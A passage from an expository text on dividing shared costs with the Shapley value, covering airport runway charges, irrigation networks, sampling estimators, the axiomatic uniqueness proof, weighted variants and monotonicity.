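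In general there are as many terms as groups, so this method requires the same cost data as the others, but it is much faster when nearly all the terms are zero. Maleki and colleagues mention marginal contribution nets, a format by Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham that describes a cost function as a list of rules about who is present. A computer can then find the shares in time proportional to the length of the list.

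### Landing charges at Birmingham

Runway costs have an even simpler structure, because a runway long enough for one aircraft also serves every smaller one. The cost of serving a group of landings is therefore the cost of the runway that its largest aircraft needs. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that this makes the Shapley value easy to calculate. The result also matches a rule that others had already proposed for landing charges.

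The rule divides the runway into lengths. Every landing needs the first length, every landing except those of the smallest type needs the second, and so on up to the last length, which only landings of the largest type need. The rule divides the cost of each length equally among the landings that need it.

This equals the average over all orders because, in any order, the first landing that needs a given length pays its full cost and later landings pay nothing for it. If k landings need that length, each comes first in 1/k of the orders, so each pays 1/k of the cost on average. An aircraft's charge is the sum of its shares for all the lengths it needs.

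Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the rule to Birmingham Airport in England for 1968–69. Young reproduces the figures. Costs and charges are in pounds, and the fourth column, calculated from the landings, gives the number that share each added length:

| Aircraft type | Landings | Annual cost of the runway it needs | Landings sharing the added length | Charge per landing |
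|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship 27 | 42 | 65,899 | 13,572 | 4.86 |
| Viscount 800 | 9,555 | 76,725 | 13,530 | 5.66 |
| Hawker Siddeley Trident | 288 | 95,200 | 3,975 | 10.30 |
| Britannia | 303 | 97,200 | 3,687 | 10.85 |
| Caravelle VI R | 151 | 97,436 | 3,384 | 10.92 |
| BAC 111 (500) | 1,315 | 98,142 | 3,233 | 11.13 |
| Vanguard 953 | 505 | 102,496 | 1,918 | 13.40 |
| Comet 4B | 1,128 | 104,849 | 1,413 | 15.07 |
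| Britannia 300 | 151 | 113,322 | 285 | 44.80 |
| Convair Coronado | 112 | 115,440 | 134 | 60.61 |
| Boeing 707 | 22 | 117,676 | 22 | 162.24 |

All 13,572 landings need the first length of runway, so each is charged £65,899/13,572, or £4.86. The Viscount needs a runway that costs £10,826 more. Dividing this by the 13,530 landings of Viscounts and larger aircraft adds £0.80, for a charge of £5.66. Computing all the charges this way takes eleven divisions, instead of an average over the 13,572! possible orders of the landings, a number with about 50,000 digits.

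The charge per landing rises steeply at the bottom of the table because so few landings share the cost of the last sections of runway. Extending the runway from the length a Coronado needs to the length a Boeing 707 needs costs only £2,236, less than 2 percent of the total, but dividing it among 22 landings adds £101.64 to the charge for each. The charge for each Viscount landing is low, but Viscounts land so often that their charges cover about 46 percent of the runway's total cost.

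The shortcut works only if one more landing costs nothing when the runway is already long enough. Littlechild and Thompson could assume this because congestion was negligible at most airports at the time. At a crowded airport, a small aircraft that delays others imposes a cost unrelated to runway length, which this calculation would leave out.

### Ditches and pipes that branch

Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, describes the same structure in irrigation. Ranchers are spread out along a ditch, and each needs only the part between the headgate and their own ranch. If the ranchers who use each segment of the ditch split the cost of its upkeep equally, each pays their Shapley value. Thomson remarks that people often come up with this rule when they first hear of the problem, and that it has been in use for many years.

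The rule also works if the ditch or pipe branches. Suppose a main pipe that costs 6 serves three farms, X, Y and Z. It then forks. One branch costs 4 and runs to X, and an extension costing 2 continues from there to Y. The other branch costs 3 and serves only Z. The shares are:

- X: 6/3 + 4/2 = 4
- Y: 6/3 + 4/2 + 2 = 6
- Z: 6/3 + 3 = 5

These add up to 15, the cost of the whole network. The argument is the same as for the runway. There is only one route from the source to each farm, so the first farm to need a section always pays for it, whichever other farms are in the group.

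Thomson warns that loops cause significant complications. For example, suppose that connecting either of two farms, X or Y, directly to the source costs 5, while a pipe between the farms costs 2. Either farm alone costs 5 and both together cost 7. The Shapley value charges each farm 3.5 because their positions are identical. But if the builders run a pipe from the source to X and then on to Y, dividing the cost of each section equally among its users charges X only 2.5 and Y 4.5. If they had started with Y, the charges would be reversed. With a loop, the sections a farm needs depend on who else is in the group, so the planner has to compute the shares from the costs of the groups instead.

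Vehicle routes raise a similar difficulty. *Fair Sharing* (2019) studies passengers who share a ride. When their priority is fixed in advance, it calculates the Shapley value efficiently, using a different technique from the one for runways. When the best route can change with every group of passengers, it uses a substitute that is easier to compute.

### Too many groups to cost

Without such a structure, the work grows very quickly with the number of players:

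| Players | Groups to cost | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 63 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

The work required by the subset formula depends on the middle column, which grows more slowly than the number of orders but still doubles with each new player. At one minute per group, a planner would need about two years to work out the cost of every group that twenty players can form.

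A cleverer formula is unlikely to remove the problem in general. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that exact computation is *#P-hard* for general cooperative games, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems. That class includes counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, for which nobody has a fast method.

Aziz, Cahan and colleagues (2014) ran into this difficulty in *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs*. They were working with a distributor in Australia and New Zealand that served nearly 20,000 locations a week with 600 vehicles and wanted to know how much each location cost to serve. They took one truck's route at a time, treating the stops as players and the cost of a group as the length of the shortest round trip from the depot through its stops. Finding that trip is the traveling salesperson problem,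 which is itself hard, and the Shapley value requires solving it for every group of stops. Even with the best available software, they found exact shares impractical to compute beyond about 15 locations.

They also proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a stop's share to within any constant factor. The proof takes a map on which roads connect only some pairs of places, sets the distance between connected places at 1, and makes every other distance enormous. If a round trip through all the places can keep to the roads, the shares are small; otherwise at least one share is enormous. Even a rough estimate of the shares would therefore be enough to determine whether such a round trip exists, which is a famously hard problem.

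The proof uses a map with distances so enormous that the direct route between two places can be longer than a detour through a third. On real roads, the shortest route is never longer than such a detour, so the theorem leaves open whether a distributor could use a fast method to approximate the shares for ordinary road distances.

Simple substitutes for the calculation can give shares far from the Shapley value. For example, if nine shops sit together 10 kilometers east of a depot and a tenth is 10 kilometers west, a truck drives 40 kilometers to serve them all. The Shapley value assigns 20 of those kilometers to the western shop and about 2.2 to each of the others. Dividing the total in proportion to each shop's distance from the depot assigns 4 kilometers to every shop, so the nine subsidize the tenth. Dividing it in proportion to the distance saved by skipping each shop assigns all 40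 to the western one, because skipping any single eastern shop saves nothing. Aziz and colleagues use this kind of layout to show that both substitutes can be off by an unlimited factor. On their test routes, three more elaborate substitutes came close to the Shapley value.

### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the players, so a planner can estimate it from a random sample of orders. The method goes back to work by Irwin Mann and Shapley in 1960. The planner draws an order at random, adds the players one at a time, records how much each adds to the cost, and repeats this with new orders. Each player's estimated share is its average incremental cost over the sample. Because the incremental costs in every order sum to the total cost, the estimated shares do too, however small the sample.

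Maleki and colleagues give a bound on the number of orders this takes. Let r be the range of a player's incremental costs, from lowest to highest, and let ε be the largest error the planner will accept. To keep the chance of a larger error below δ, it is enough to sample

m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders, where ln is the natural logarithm. The bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved, and it holds whatever pattern the incremental costs follow. The same sample can serve all the players, but with n players there are n chances of a large error. Allowing each player a chance of only δ/n keeps the overall chance below δ, and the bound becomes

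m = r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²),

with r now the largest range of any player.

Suppose there are 100 players and the planner wants 95 percent confidence that every estimated share differs from the true share by at most 5 percent of r. Then ε = 0.05r and δ = 0.05, so m is ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,659 orders. Each order requires at most 100 cost figures, so the estimate needs at most about 165,900, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ for an exact calculation. Doubling the number of players adds only about 140 orders, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of orders.

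However, the bound limits the error relative to the range, not relative to the player's bill. Lund adds between 1.70 and 15.88 million crowns, so 5 percent of its range is 0.71 million, or about 7 percent of its share. For the Boeing 707 at Birmingham, one landing can add between nothing and £117,676, so 5 percent of the range is about 36 times its charge of £162.24. Getting within 5 percent of the charge itself would take about 1.4 billion orders under the same bound, so sampling is a poor replacement for the runway rule where that rule applies.

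The planner also needs to know r before starting. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017), which applied the method to Italy's national assessment of research, calculates r as the difference between what a player brings alone and what it adds when joining last. For costs, this works if the cost function is concave. It fails for Lund, which adds 6.40 million crowns when it joins last but only 1.70 million when it joins units A, K, M and T. Lund's range would be calculated as 9.48 million instead of 14.18 million, and the planner would sample too few orders for the guarantee to hold.

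Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it has to hold for the worst possible pattern of costs. Under the bound, guaranteeing an error below 0.71 million crowns for Lund alone takes 738 orders, more than the 720 that exist. But the standard deviation of Lund's incremental costs is about 4.3 million, so an average over 738 random orders would typically be off by only 0.16 million.

Planners can estimate that standard deviation from the sample itself and use the normal curve to judge the likely error. Maleki and colleagues object that this is strictly valid only as the sample grows without limit, and that the error of the approximation is unknown for any finite sample. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, tried the normal approximation on a related method that samples groups instead of orders, and it was accurate with as few as 256 draws in their four-player example. The approximation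 needs far more draws when incremental costs are usually small and occasionally huge, like those of the Boeing 707.

Aziz and colleagues measured the error on 50 random delivery problems with ten stops each. After 100 orders, the average error was about 10 percent per stop and the largest was about 20 percent. But ten stops form only 1,023 groups, and 100 orders can require up to 1,000 cost figures, so sampling saves little at that size. It saves more as the number of players increases. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, divide a bank's risk capital, the reserve it must hold against losses, among its business units. They recommend the exact formula for a small number of units and sampling for more, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units under the exact formula but only linearly under sampling. They say this keeps the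 method practical for tens of units.

### Getting more out of each cost figure

If cost figures are expensive, the sample is worth choosing carefully. Maleki and colleagues propose *stratified sampling*, in which each group size is sampled separately. This helps when incremental costs depend strongly on group size, as Lund's do. Differences between group sizes account for about 60 percent of the variance in Lund's incremental costs, and sampling an equal number from each size removes that part of the error. But because the planner samples for each player separately, the estimated shares may no longer add up to the total.

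Another technique is to follow each random order with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact shares if the Harsanyi term is zero for every group of three or more. The term for a pair goes to whichever of the two joins later, and reversing the order gives it to the other, so each gets half. The three towns don't meet the condition, because the term for ABC is −0.8. Averaging the orders A, B, C and C, B, A gives charges of 5.9, 3.8 and 0.9 million dollars. These charges split the pair terms correctly, but they divide the three-town saving equally between A and C and give B none of it.

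Fumagalli and colleagues explain why a similar pairing works more generally. They show that the Shapley value depends only on the difference between the cost of serving each group and the cost of serving everyone outside it. Calculating the two costs as a pair gives this difference directly. Suppose an engineer raises the estimates for serving A alone and for serving B and C together by a million dollars each. No town's share changes, because the effects cancel out across the joining orders. A pays more when it joins first and less when it joins last. When B or C joins second, it pays less if A joined first and more if the other did.

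Their method, OddSHAP, fits a formula to these differences and calculates the shares from it. They tested it with about 100 cost evaluations per player. On a problem with 101 players, the mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 2.7 for plain sampling of orders. With 79 players, it was 0.000058 instead of 0.0035. Because these errors are squared, the 60-fold reduction with 79 players means the typical error is about eight times smaller.

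*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) also fits a model to the sampled groups, but then uses the sample to correct the model's errors. Without this correction, a model that never fits the true costs can give wrong shares however large the sample. The paper reports errors up to 11 times lower than those from sampling orders, and up to 3.4 times lower than those from the best earlier method.

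These methods choose which groups to evaluate without using the costs they have already found. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead updates a statistical model after each evaluation and picks the group that should most reduce the uncertainty about the shares. This saves evaluations, but the computation between them is slow, and a run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with the pairing of groups and made it 233 to 1,634 times faster. Across problems with 13 to 111 players, it had the lowest average error at every sample size tested, though other methods did better on a few of the smaller problems. It needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy, and the extra computation was worthwhile when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second.

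The recent tests all come from machine learning, where the players are usually a model's inputs and the "cost" is its prediction. The same mathematics applies to shared costs, but the size of the gains may differ because it depends on how regular the cost function is. In engineering work, estimating the cost of one group may take days, far longer than the threshold of a tenth of a second, so methods that need fewer evaluations seem well suited to it.

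All of these methods still assume that someone can supply the cost of any group they select, a source Maleki and colleagues call an oracle. A bank comes close to having one, because it can recalculate the risk of any combination of business units from data it already holds, and a distributor can run its routing software on any set of stops. A water planner, however, has to design a system for each group. With the 18 Skåne municipalities as separate players, Hoeffding's bound would require 1,316 orders and up to 23,688 cost figures to get within 5 percent of the range. That is less than a tenth of the 262,143 groups, but the study produced only 63 figures. A random order could also easily require the cost of supplying three towns at opposite ends of the region that nobody would consider connecting.

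## The four axioms and why only one rule meets them

A town needs a reason to pay its share beyond the fact that the share can be computed. Shapley's 1953 paper offered one by stating general conditions, or *axioms*, that a fair division should meet, and proving that only one rule meets them all. A town that accepts the axioms therefore has to accept its charge.

### Four demands on a bill

People who share a bill expect their payments to cover it and leave nothing over. If N is the set of all players and xᵢ is the charge to player i, full cost recovery means

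x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = c(N).

Under *symmetry*, players i and j pay equal charges if replacing one with the other never changes a group's cost. Formally, xᵢ = xⱼ whenever c(S with i) = c(S with j) for every group S that contains neither of them.

The *dummy axiom* requires that a player who never adds to the cost pay nothing. Formally, xᵢ = 0 if c(S with i) = c(S) for every group S that player i could join, including the empty one. Few real users meet this condition. New York adds nothing to the lecturer's fare when Boston is the only other stop, but a trip to New York alone costs $120, so the New York sponsor is not a dummy player.

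Finally, a bill-payer expects to owe the same whether the costs arrive on one invoice or two. Suppose a waterworks keeps separate accounts for construction and running costs, and their cost functions c′ and c″ add up to c for every group. *Additivity* requires that

xᵢ(c′ + c″) = xᵢ(c′) + xᵢ(c″).

Some papers, such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), replace additivity with the slightly stronger axiom of *linearity*, under which doubling every cost doubles every charge. Additivity is enough for the proof below.

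Shapley's own list had only three axioms, because one of them combined two of the four. Von Hohenbalken and Levesque (1978), in *Generalized Shapley Values by Simplicial Sampling*, explain that this axiom uses a *carrier*, a set of players such that nobody outside it affects any group's cost. It requires the charges within every carrier to add up to the carrier's cost. All the players together form a carrier, so the charges cover the total. If player D is a dummy, everyone except D also forms a carrier with the same total cost, which leaves D with a charge of zero.

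### The proof, with the three towns

The Shapley value meets all four axioms. In every order, the players' incremental costs add up to the total cost, so their averages do too. A dummy player adds nothing in any order, so its average is zero. If two interchangeable players swap places in an order, they also swap incremental costs. The average includes both orders with equal weight, so the two players get equal shares. A player's incremental cost in a combined account is the sum of its incremental costs in the separate accounts, and the same is true of the averages.

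Proving that no other rule meets the axioms is harder. Young begins with cost functions simple enough that the axioms determine the charges directly. In each of these, the only cost is a surcharge of w that is due when every member of some group R takes part, so any group that contains all of R costs w and every other group costs nothing. If R consists of towns A and B, for example, serving A with C costs nothing, but serving A with B costs w.

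Three of the axioms determine who pays this surcharge:

- Players outside R never change a group's cost, so by the dummy axiom they pay nothing.
- The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they pay equal amounts.
- The charges must add up to w, so each of the r members of R pays w/r.

The same reasoning applies if w is negative, which makes the surcharge a discount.

Any cost function is a sum of such surcharges and discounts, called the Harsanyi terms of its groups. A group's cost equals the sum of its own term and the terms of all smaller groups within it, so B and C together cost 4.2 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 5.3 million dollars.

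Additivity completes the proof. The charges for the whole cost function have to equal the sum of the charges for its pieces, and the other axioms have already fixed those. For the three towns, in millions of dollars:

| Surcharge applies when these take part | Amount | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A and B | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
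| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A, B and C | −0.8 | −0.267 | −0.267 | −0.267 |
| Total | 10.6 | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

The axioms leave no freedom in any row, so any rule that meets all four must produce the bottom line.

The proof applies the axioms to cost functions that no waterworks has ever had, and a town might accept them for its own water bill but not for every cost imaginable. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for cost functions made by adding and subtracting the *subgames* of the town's own cost function. A subgame keeps the costs of one group's members and ignores everybody else.

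The rows of the table belong to this smaller collection. The fourth row, for example, is the subgame in which only A and B matter, minus the subgame in which only A matters and the subgame in which only B matters. The result is the discount, 10.3 − 6.5 − 4.2 = −0.4, for any group that contains both A and B, and zero for every other group. The three towns therefore have to accept the axioms only for tables derived from their own.

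### Rules that fail only one axiom

Dropping any one of the axioms would let other rules qualify. If the charges did not have to cover the cost, the towns could pay the last-in charges of 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3 million dollars, which meet the other three axioms but leave 2.4 million unpaid. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber describe all the rules that remain without this axiom. They dropped it to study what a role in a game is worth to whoever plays it, but they regard it as a natural requirement for fair division.

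Without symmetry, the planner could fix the order of joining in advance. In Young's example with three identical players, a fixed order would charge them 6, 1 and 4. These charges cover the cost, a dummy player would still pay nothing, and the incremental costs add up across accounts. A weighted average of several fixed orders also meets the other three axioms, so many rules remain. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, keep full cost recovery and linearity and add a condition they call reasonableness. They show that every such rule is a mixture of rules from one special class.

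Equal division fails only the dummy axiom. If a fourth town joined the waterworks without adding to any group's cost, it would owe 2.65 million dollars, a quarter of the total.

Equal division charges each of the three towns 3.53 million, which happens to equal B's Shapley charge. If supplying A and C without B cost 7.9 million instead of 8.0 million, B's Shapley charge would rise to 3.57 million, while an equal share would still be 3.53 million.

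The *nucleolus*, which makes the saving of the worst-treated group as large as possible, fails only additivity. To see this, suppose the waterworks divides its costs into two accounts:

| Group served | Pumping | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 1.6 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
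| A, B and C | 2.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

In the pumping account, A and B save 0.4 million by sharing, and C makes no difference. The nucleolus gives A and B 0.2 million each and C nothing. In the other account it gives each town a saving of 0.4 million. But if the planner uses only the totals, each town saves about 0.53 million. The charges therefore depend on the bookkeeping:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
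| Nucleolus, one account | 5.97 | 3.67 | 0.97 |
| Nucleolus, two accounts | 5.90 | 3.60 | 1.10 |
| Shapley value, either way | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

### Whether the accounts should matter

Under the nucleolus, C would argue for a single account and the other two towns for separate ones. Companies sort their costs into categories such as operations, maintenance, interest and marketing, and dividing each category separately is convenient. Young argues for additivity because the total each party pays should not depend on which categories the accountant chose.

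The best-known objection to additivity comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. They argued that two problems faced together have a structure of their own, so people need not treat them separately, and the combination's value to a player need not be the sum of the two values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms.

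This could happen with the two accounts because C contributes nothing to the saving on pumping, but A and B save nothing in the other account unless C joins them. If the towns negotiated over everything at once, C could demand part of the pumping saving in return for joining. The nucleolus in effect gives C 0.13 million dollars of that saving when there is only one account. The Shapley value never gives C any of it, because C's share of each account depends only on what C adds to that account.

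Young's argument seems stronger for dividing a bill, because the towns have already decided to build and the accounts are only labels on the same invoices. Luce and Raiffa's objection carries more weight when the charges are meant to predict what the towns would agree on by bargaining, since a negotiator would hardly ignore leverage from another part of the deal.

Additivity also assumes that the accounts add up to the total cost, which they may not when c(S) is a least cost. Suppose A and B could use narrow pipes for 3.0 million dollars and spend 7.3 million on everything else, or use wide pipes for 4.0 million and spend 6.5 million on everything else. The cheapest system costs 10.3 million, but the lowest figures for pipes and for everything else add up to 9.5 million, which no system achieves. A planner who keeps separate accounts should therefore choose one design for each group and split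 its costs among the accounts, rather than minimize each account separately.

A more recent criticism concerns rankings. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) constructs two four-player games in which adding the players from highest to lowest Shapley value gives the best possible average result along the way. When the two games are added together, ordering the players by their summed Shapley values gives the worst average of all 24 possible orders. This doesn't affect a bill, which requires amounts and not a ranking, but it would matter to a firm that used the shares to decide which departments to open first, one of the uses closest to Shubik's original purpose.

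Rejecting additivity also does not require rejecting the Shapley value. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, derive the rule by replacing additivity with protections against manipulation, and Young derives it from a condition called strong monotonicity.

### What symmetry leaves out

Symmetry is harder to accept when the players differ in a way that is not reflected in the costs. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to supply either of two towns alone and $8 million to supply both together. Swapping the towns changes no cost, so each pays $4 million. If one has 40,000 residents and the other 10,000, that is $100 per resident in the larger town and $400 in the smaller one.

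The cost function has to contain everything relevant to the division, which Young describes as a very significant assumption. Population, water use and ability to pay count only to the extent that they change the costs, so the Shapley value cannot account for poverty among the smaller town's residents.

Shapley stated the assumption explicitly in a 1951 working paper. As Dubey (2024) points out in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, "Axiom I" of that paper makes the value depend only on what each group can obtain or, in this case, what it costs. The axiom does not appear in the version published in 1953, because by then game theorists had come to identify a game with those figures.

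Dubey uses the old axiom to defend equal sharing. If only the costs matter, a planner may replace the waterworks with any other project that has the same cost table, including one where the fair division is obvious. Dubey proves that every cost table matches a set of facilities, each with a fixed cost and a fixed list of users. For the three towns, the facilities would be:

| Users | Cost of the facility |
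|---|---|
| A only | 5.3 |
| B only | 2.6 |
| C only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 1.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 1.2 |
| A, B and C | −0.8 |

Serving A alone costs 5.3 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 6.5 million dollars, the total for the four facilities on A's list. Splitting the cost of each facility equally among its users gives the Shapley charges. For example, A pays 5.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.267 = 6.033 million dollars. Dubey put the general problem to high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians who knew no game theory, and they all considered this split obvious.

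However, the facility that all three towns use has a negative cost. It amounts to a grant of 0.8 million dollars that arrives as soon as any town joins, and people may be less sure how to divide a grant than a cost. Someone who thinks population matters also won't accept the argument, because they dispute replacing the waterworks with facilities, a step that keeps the costs and discards everything else about the towns.

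Another response is to describe the players more fully and apply symmetry to the fuller description. Von Hohenbalken and Levesque record which players belong to the same clique, a group that tends to act together, and assign lower probability to orders that separate its members. In their three-player example, the third player comes between the two members of a clique about 15 percent of the time, instead of a third. They argue that Shapley's three axioms still hold, because two players now count as interchangeable only if both their costs and their cliques match. Symmetry therefore has little content until someone decides which facts about the players to include.

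### Weights, and who chooses them

The usual way to include such facts is to give each player a weight, as with the sponsors and their numbers of lectures. Kalai and Samet (1987) show in *On Weighted Shapley Values* that there are two ways to do this, and that one can raise a player's bill when the other lowers it.

Suppose the towns with 40,000 and 10,000 residents have weights of 4 and 1. Each adds $3 million to the cost if it joins last, which leaves $2 million of shared cost. Dividing that in proportion to the weights charges the larger town 3 + 1.6 = $4.6 million and the smaller one 3 + 0.4 = $3.4 million, or $115 and $340 per resident. But separate supply would cost each town $5 million, so cooperation saves them $2 million in total. Dividing the saving by the same weights charges the larger town 5 − 1.6 = $3.4 million and the smaller one 5 − 0.4 = $4.6 million, which widens the gap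 to $85 and $460 per resident.

For the general calculation, a planner can apply the weights either to Dubey's facilities or to the Harsanyi terms. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the charges in millions of dollars are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |
| Weights applied to the facilities | 6.22 | 3.61 | 0.77 |
| Weights applied to the Harsanyi terms | 5.86 | 3.51 | 1.23 |

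Both methods still average over the orders in which the towns can join, but the orders are no longer equally likely. For the facilities, the planner fills the order from the front, choosing each town from those not yet placed with probability proportional to its weight. A therefore tends to join early, when its incremental cost is high. For the Harsanyi terms, the planner fills the order from the back, so A tends to join late.

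Kalai and Samet recommend the facility method for sharing costs and the other method for sharing revenue. With two players, swapping their weights turns one method into the other. Kalai and Samet prove that with three or more players, no change of weights does this, and the methods agree only when all the weights are equal.

This leads to an argument for the ordinary Shapley value. Kalai and Samet derive each method by replacing symmetry with a condition on groups whose members act as one. For the facility method, the condition applies to groups in which any single member causes the same cost as all of them together, like several lectures in the same city. For the other method, it applies to groups that have no effect on the cost until every member is present. In each case, the members must divide their combined charge as they would if it were the only cost to share. A planner with at least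 three players who wants both conditions and the other axioms must use equal weights, which give the ordinary Shapley value. This result also requires that, when adding players never lowers the cost, every player who raises it is charged a positive amount.

Weights can also change a town's bill only within limits, because each charge is still an average of incremental costs. Whatever the weights are, A pays between 5.3 and 6.5 million dollars, and C pays at least 0.3 million, even if it can't afford that much. None of the three towns can pay more than it would alone. Dividing a bill purely by population can charge a town more than that. In the two-town example, the larger town would pay 6.4 of the 8 million dollars, although it could supply itself for 5 million.

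Choosing the weights is harder. Kalai and Samet say that their axioms do not determine which weights to use. They suggest considering bargaining ability, patience or past experience, but a town has little reason to pay more for water because its neighbor negotiates well. Population, water use and income would each give different weights, and each town would probably favor the measure that lowers its own bill.

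Kalai and Samet justify weighting by size in two special cases. If one member of a constituency is enough to cause its whole cost, weighting the constituencies by size under the facility method gives the same charges as making every member a player. That is why weighting the sponsors by their lectures gave the same charges as treating the six lectures as separate players. The same holds under the other method if a constituency adds its cost only when every member is present. A waterworks fits neither case, because supplying half of a town usually costs something, but less than supplying all of it. Population weights may still be reasonable there, but they need a different justification.

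Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) avoid the choice by taking the weights from the cost function. They divide each Harsanyi term among the players involved in proportion to their stand-alone costs, which are 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars for the three towns. The charges come to about 5.83 million dollars for A, 3.47 million for B and 1.30 million for C. But the weights change from one account to another, so additivity fails. If the planner divides the cost of pumping separately from the other costs, B's bill falls by about 0.04 million dollars, so the towns again have a reason to argue about the choice of accounts.

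## Other principles that lead to the same rule

Several other conditions lead to the Shapley value without additivity. Most start from a complaint someone sharing a bill might make, such as a manager's complaint that cutting costs raised her charge.

### Managers who cut their costs

Firms recalculate overhead charges regularly as their costs change. Young warns that some rules then reward inefficiency. Suppose that A, B and C are divisions of a firm instead of towns, with the same cost table as before, and that each pays the same fraction of its stand-alone cost. A pays $5.65 million. A's manager then cuts $50,000 from the cost of every group that includes A, while B's manager lets costs rise by $1 million in every group that includes B. The total rises to $11.55 million, and A now owes

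11.55 × 6.45/13.15 = $5.67 million.

A's manager saved money but pays about $18,000 more. Under the Shapley value, A's charge would fall by $50,000 and B's would rise by $1 million.

*Strong monotonicity* requires that if each of a player's incremental costs falls or stays the same, the player's charge must not rise, whatever happens to the other players' costs. The Shapley value meets this condition because it is an average of the player's incremental costs. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), Young proved that no other rule combines strong monotonicity with symmetry and full cost recovery. The proof uses neither additivity nor the dummy axiom.

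Under strong monotonicity, a player's charge can depend only on its own incremental costs. If these are the same in two cost tables, the charge can't rise when the planner switches from either table to the other, so it must be the same in both. A planner can therefore find A's charge from a simpler table with the same incremental costs for A.

Those incremental costs depend only on the Harsanyi terms of groups that include A. Dropping all the others leaves 6.5 for A alone, −0.4 for A and B, and −0.8 for all three, a total of 5.3 million dollars. The charges in this simpler table are:

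- **C:** Only the −0.8 term includes C, so C's charge is the same as if that were the only term. The three players would then be interchangeable, which makes C's charge −0.267.
- **B:** The −0.4 and −0.8 terms both include B. If they were the only terms, the total would be −1.2 and C's charge would still be −0.267. A and B would be interchangeable and would split the other −0.933, so B's charge is −0.467.
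- **A:** A pays the rest, 5.3 + 0.267 + 0.467 = 6.033.

This is A's Shapley charge. The general proof works the same way, removing terms until the remaining players are interchangeable.

A weaker condition requires only that nobody's bill fall when an overrun raises the cost of the joint project but not the cost of serving any smaller group. Young shows that the SCRB method fails even this test, using adapted Tennessee Valley Authority figures with a total cost of $515 million. An overrun of $3 million raises the charges for navigation by $1.21 million and for flood control by $1.96 million, but lowers the charge for power by $0.17 million. The nucleolus fails in the Skåne study, where unit K pays 0.49 million crowns less if the joint system costs 4 million more. The Shapley value divides any such overrun equally among the players. However, monotonicity can conflict with the requirement that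 no group pay more than its stand-alone cost.

That equal division also weakens a manager's incentive to save. If A's manager finds a saving of $300,000 that works only when all three divisions share the plant, A's charge falls by only $100,000. A manager keeps the whole saving only if it applies to every group the division could join.

Another manager's success can raise A's charge. Suppose B finds a cheaper way to supply itself alone, which lowers c(B) from $4.2 million to $3.9 million and changes no other cost. A's incremental cost of joining B rises from $6.1 million to $6.4 million, so A pays $50,000 more. C also pays $50,000 more, and B pays $100,000 less. Strong monotonicity allows this because one of A's incremental costs has risen. Yet A's manager did nothing, and B won't use the cheaper source if the joint plant goes ahead. Young's argument is therefore most convincing when managers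 mainly control costs that their divisions would add to any group.

Young also reports that, for a firm that makes its products in variable quantities, strong monotonicity and a counterpart of symmetry lead to *Aumann–Shapley pricing*. The price per unit of each product is its marginal cost, averaged as all outputs grow in proportion from zero to their planned levels.

### What two towns do for each other

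Towns that share a plant may also compare what they gain from each other's participation. If the three towns pay in proportion to their stand-alone costs, B's participation lowers A's bill by about $850,000, from $6.5 million to $5.65 million. A's participation lowers B's bill by only about $260,000, from $3.91 million (its share of a plant with C) to $3.65 million.

Under *balanced contributions*, A's presence must change B's bill by exactly as much as B's presence changes A's. Casajus and colleagues wanted to keep this property when outsiders affect the costs. In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, Myerson imagines players who plan their cooperation in a series of meetings, each of which must benefit everyone present equally. He proves that only one rule achieves this, and that it is also the only one with balanced contributions. Under this rule, A could threaten to stay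 away from every meeting, but B would lose no more from A's withdrawal than A would lose from B's.

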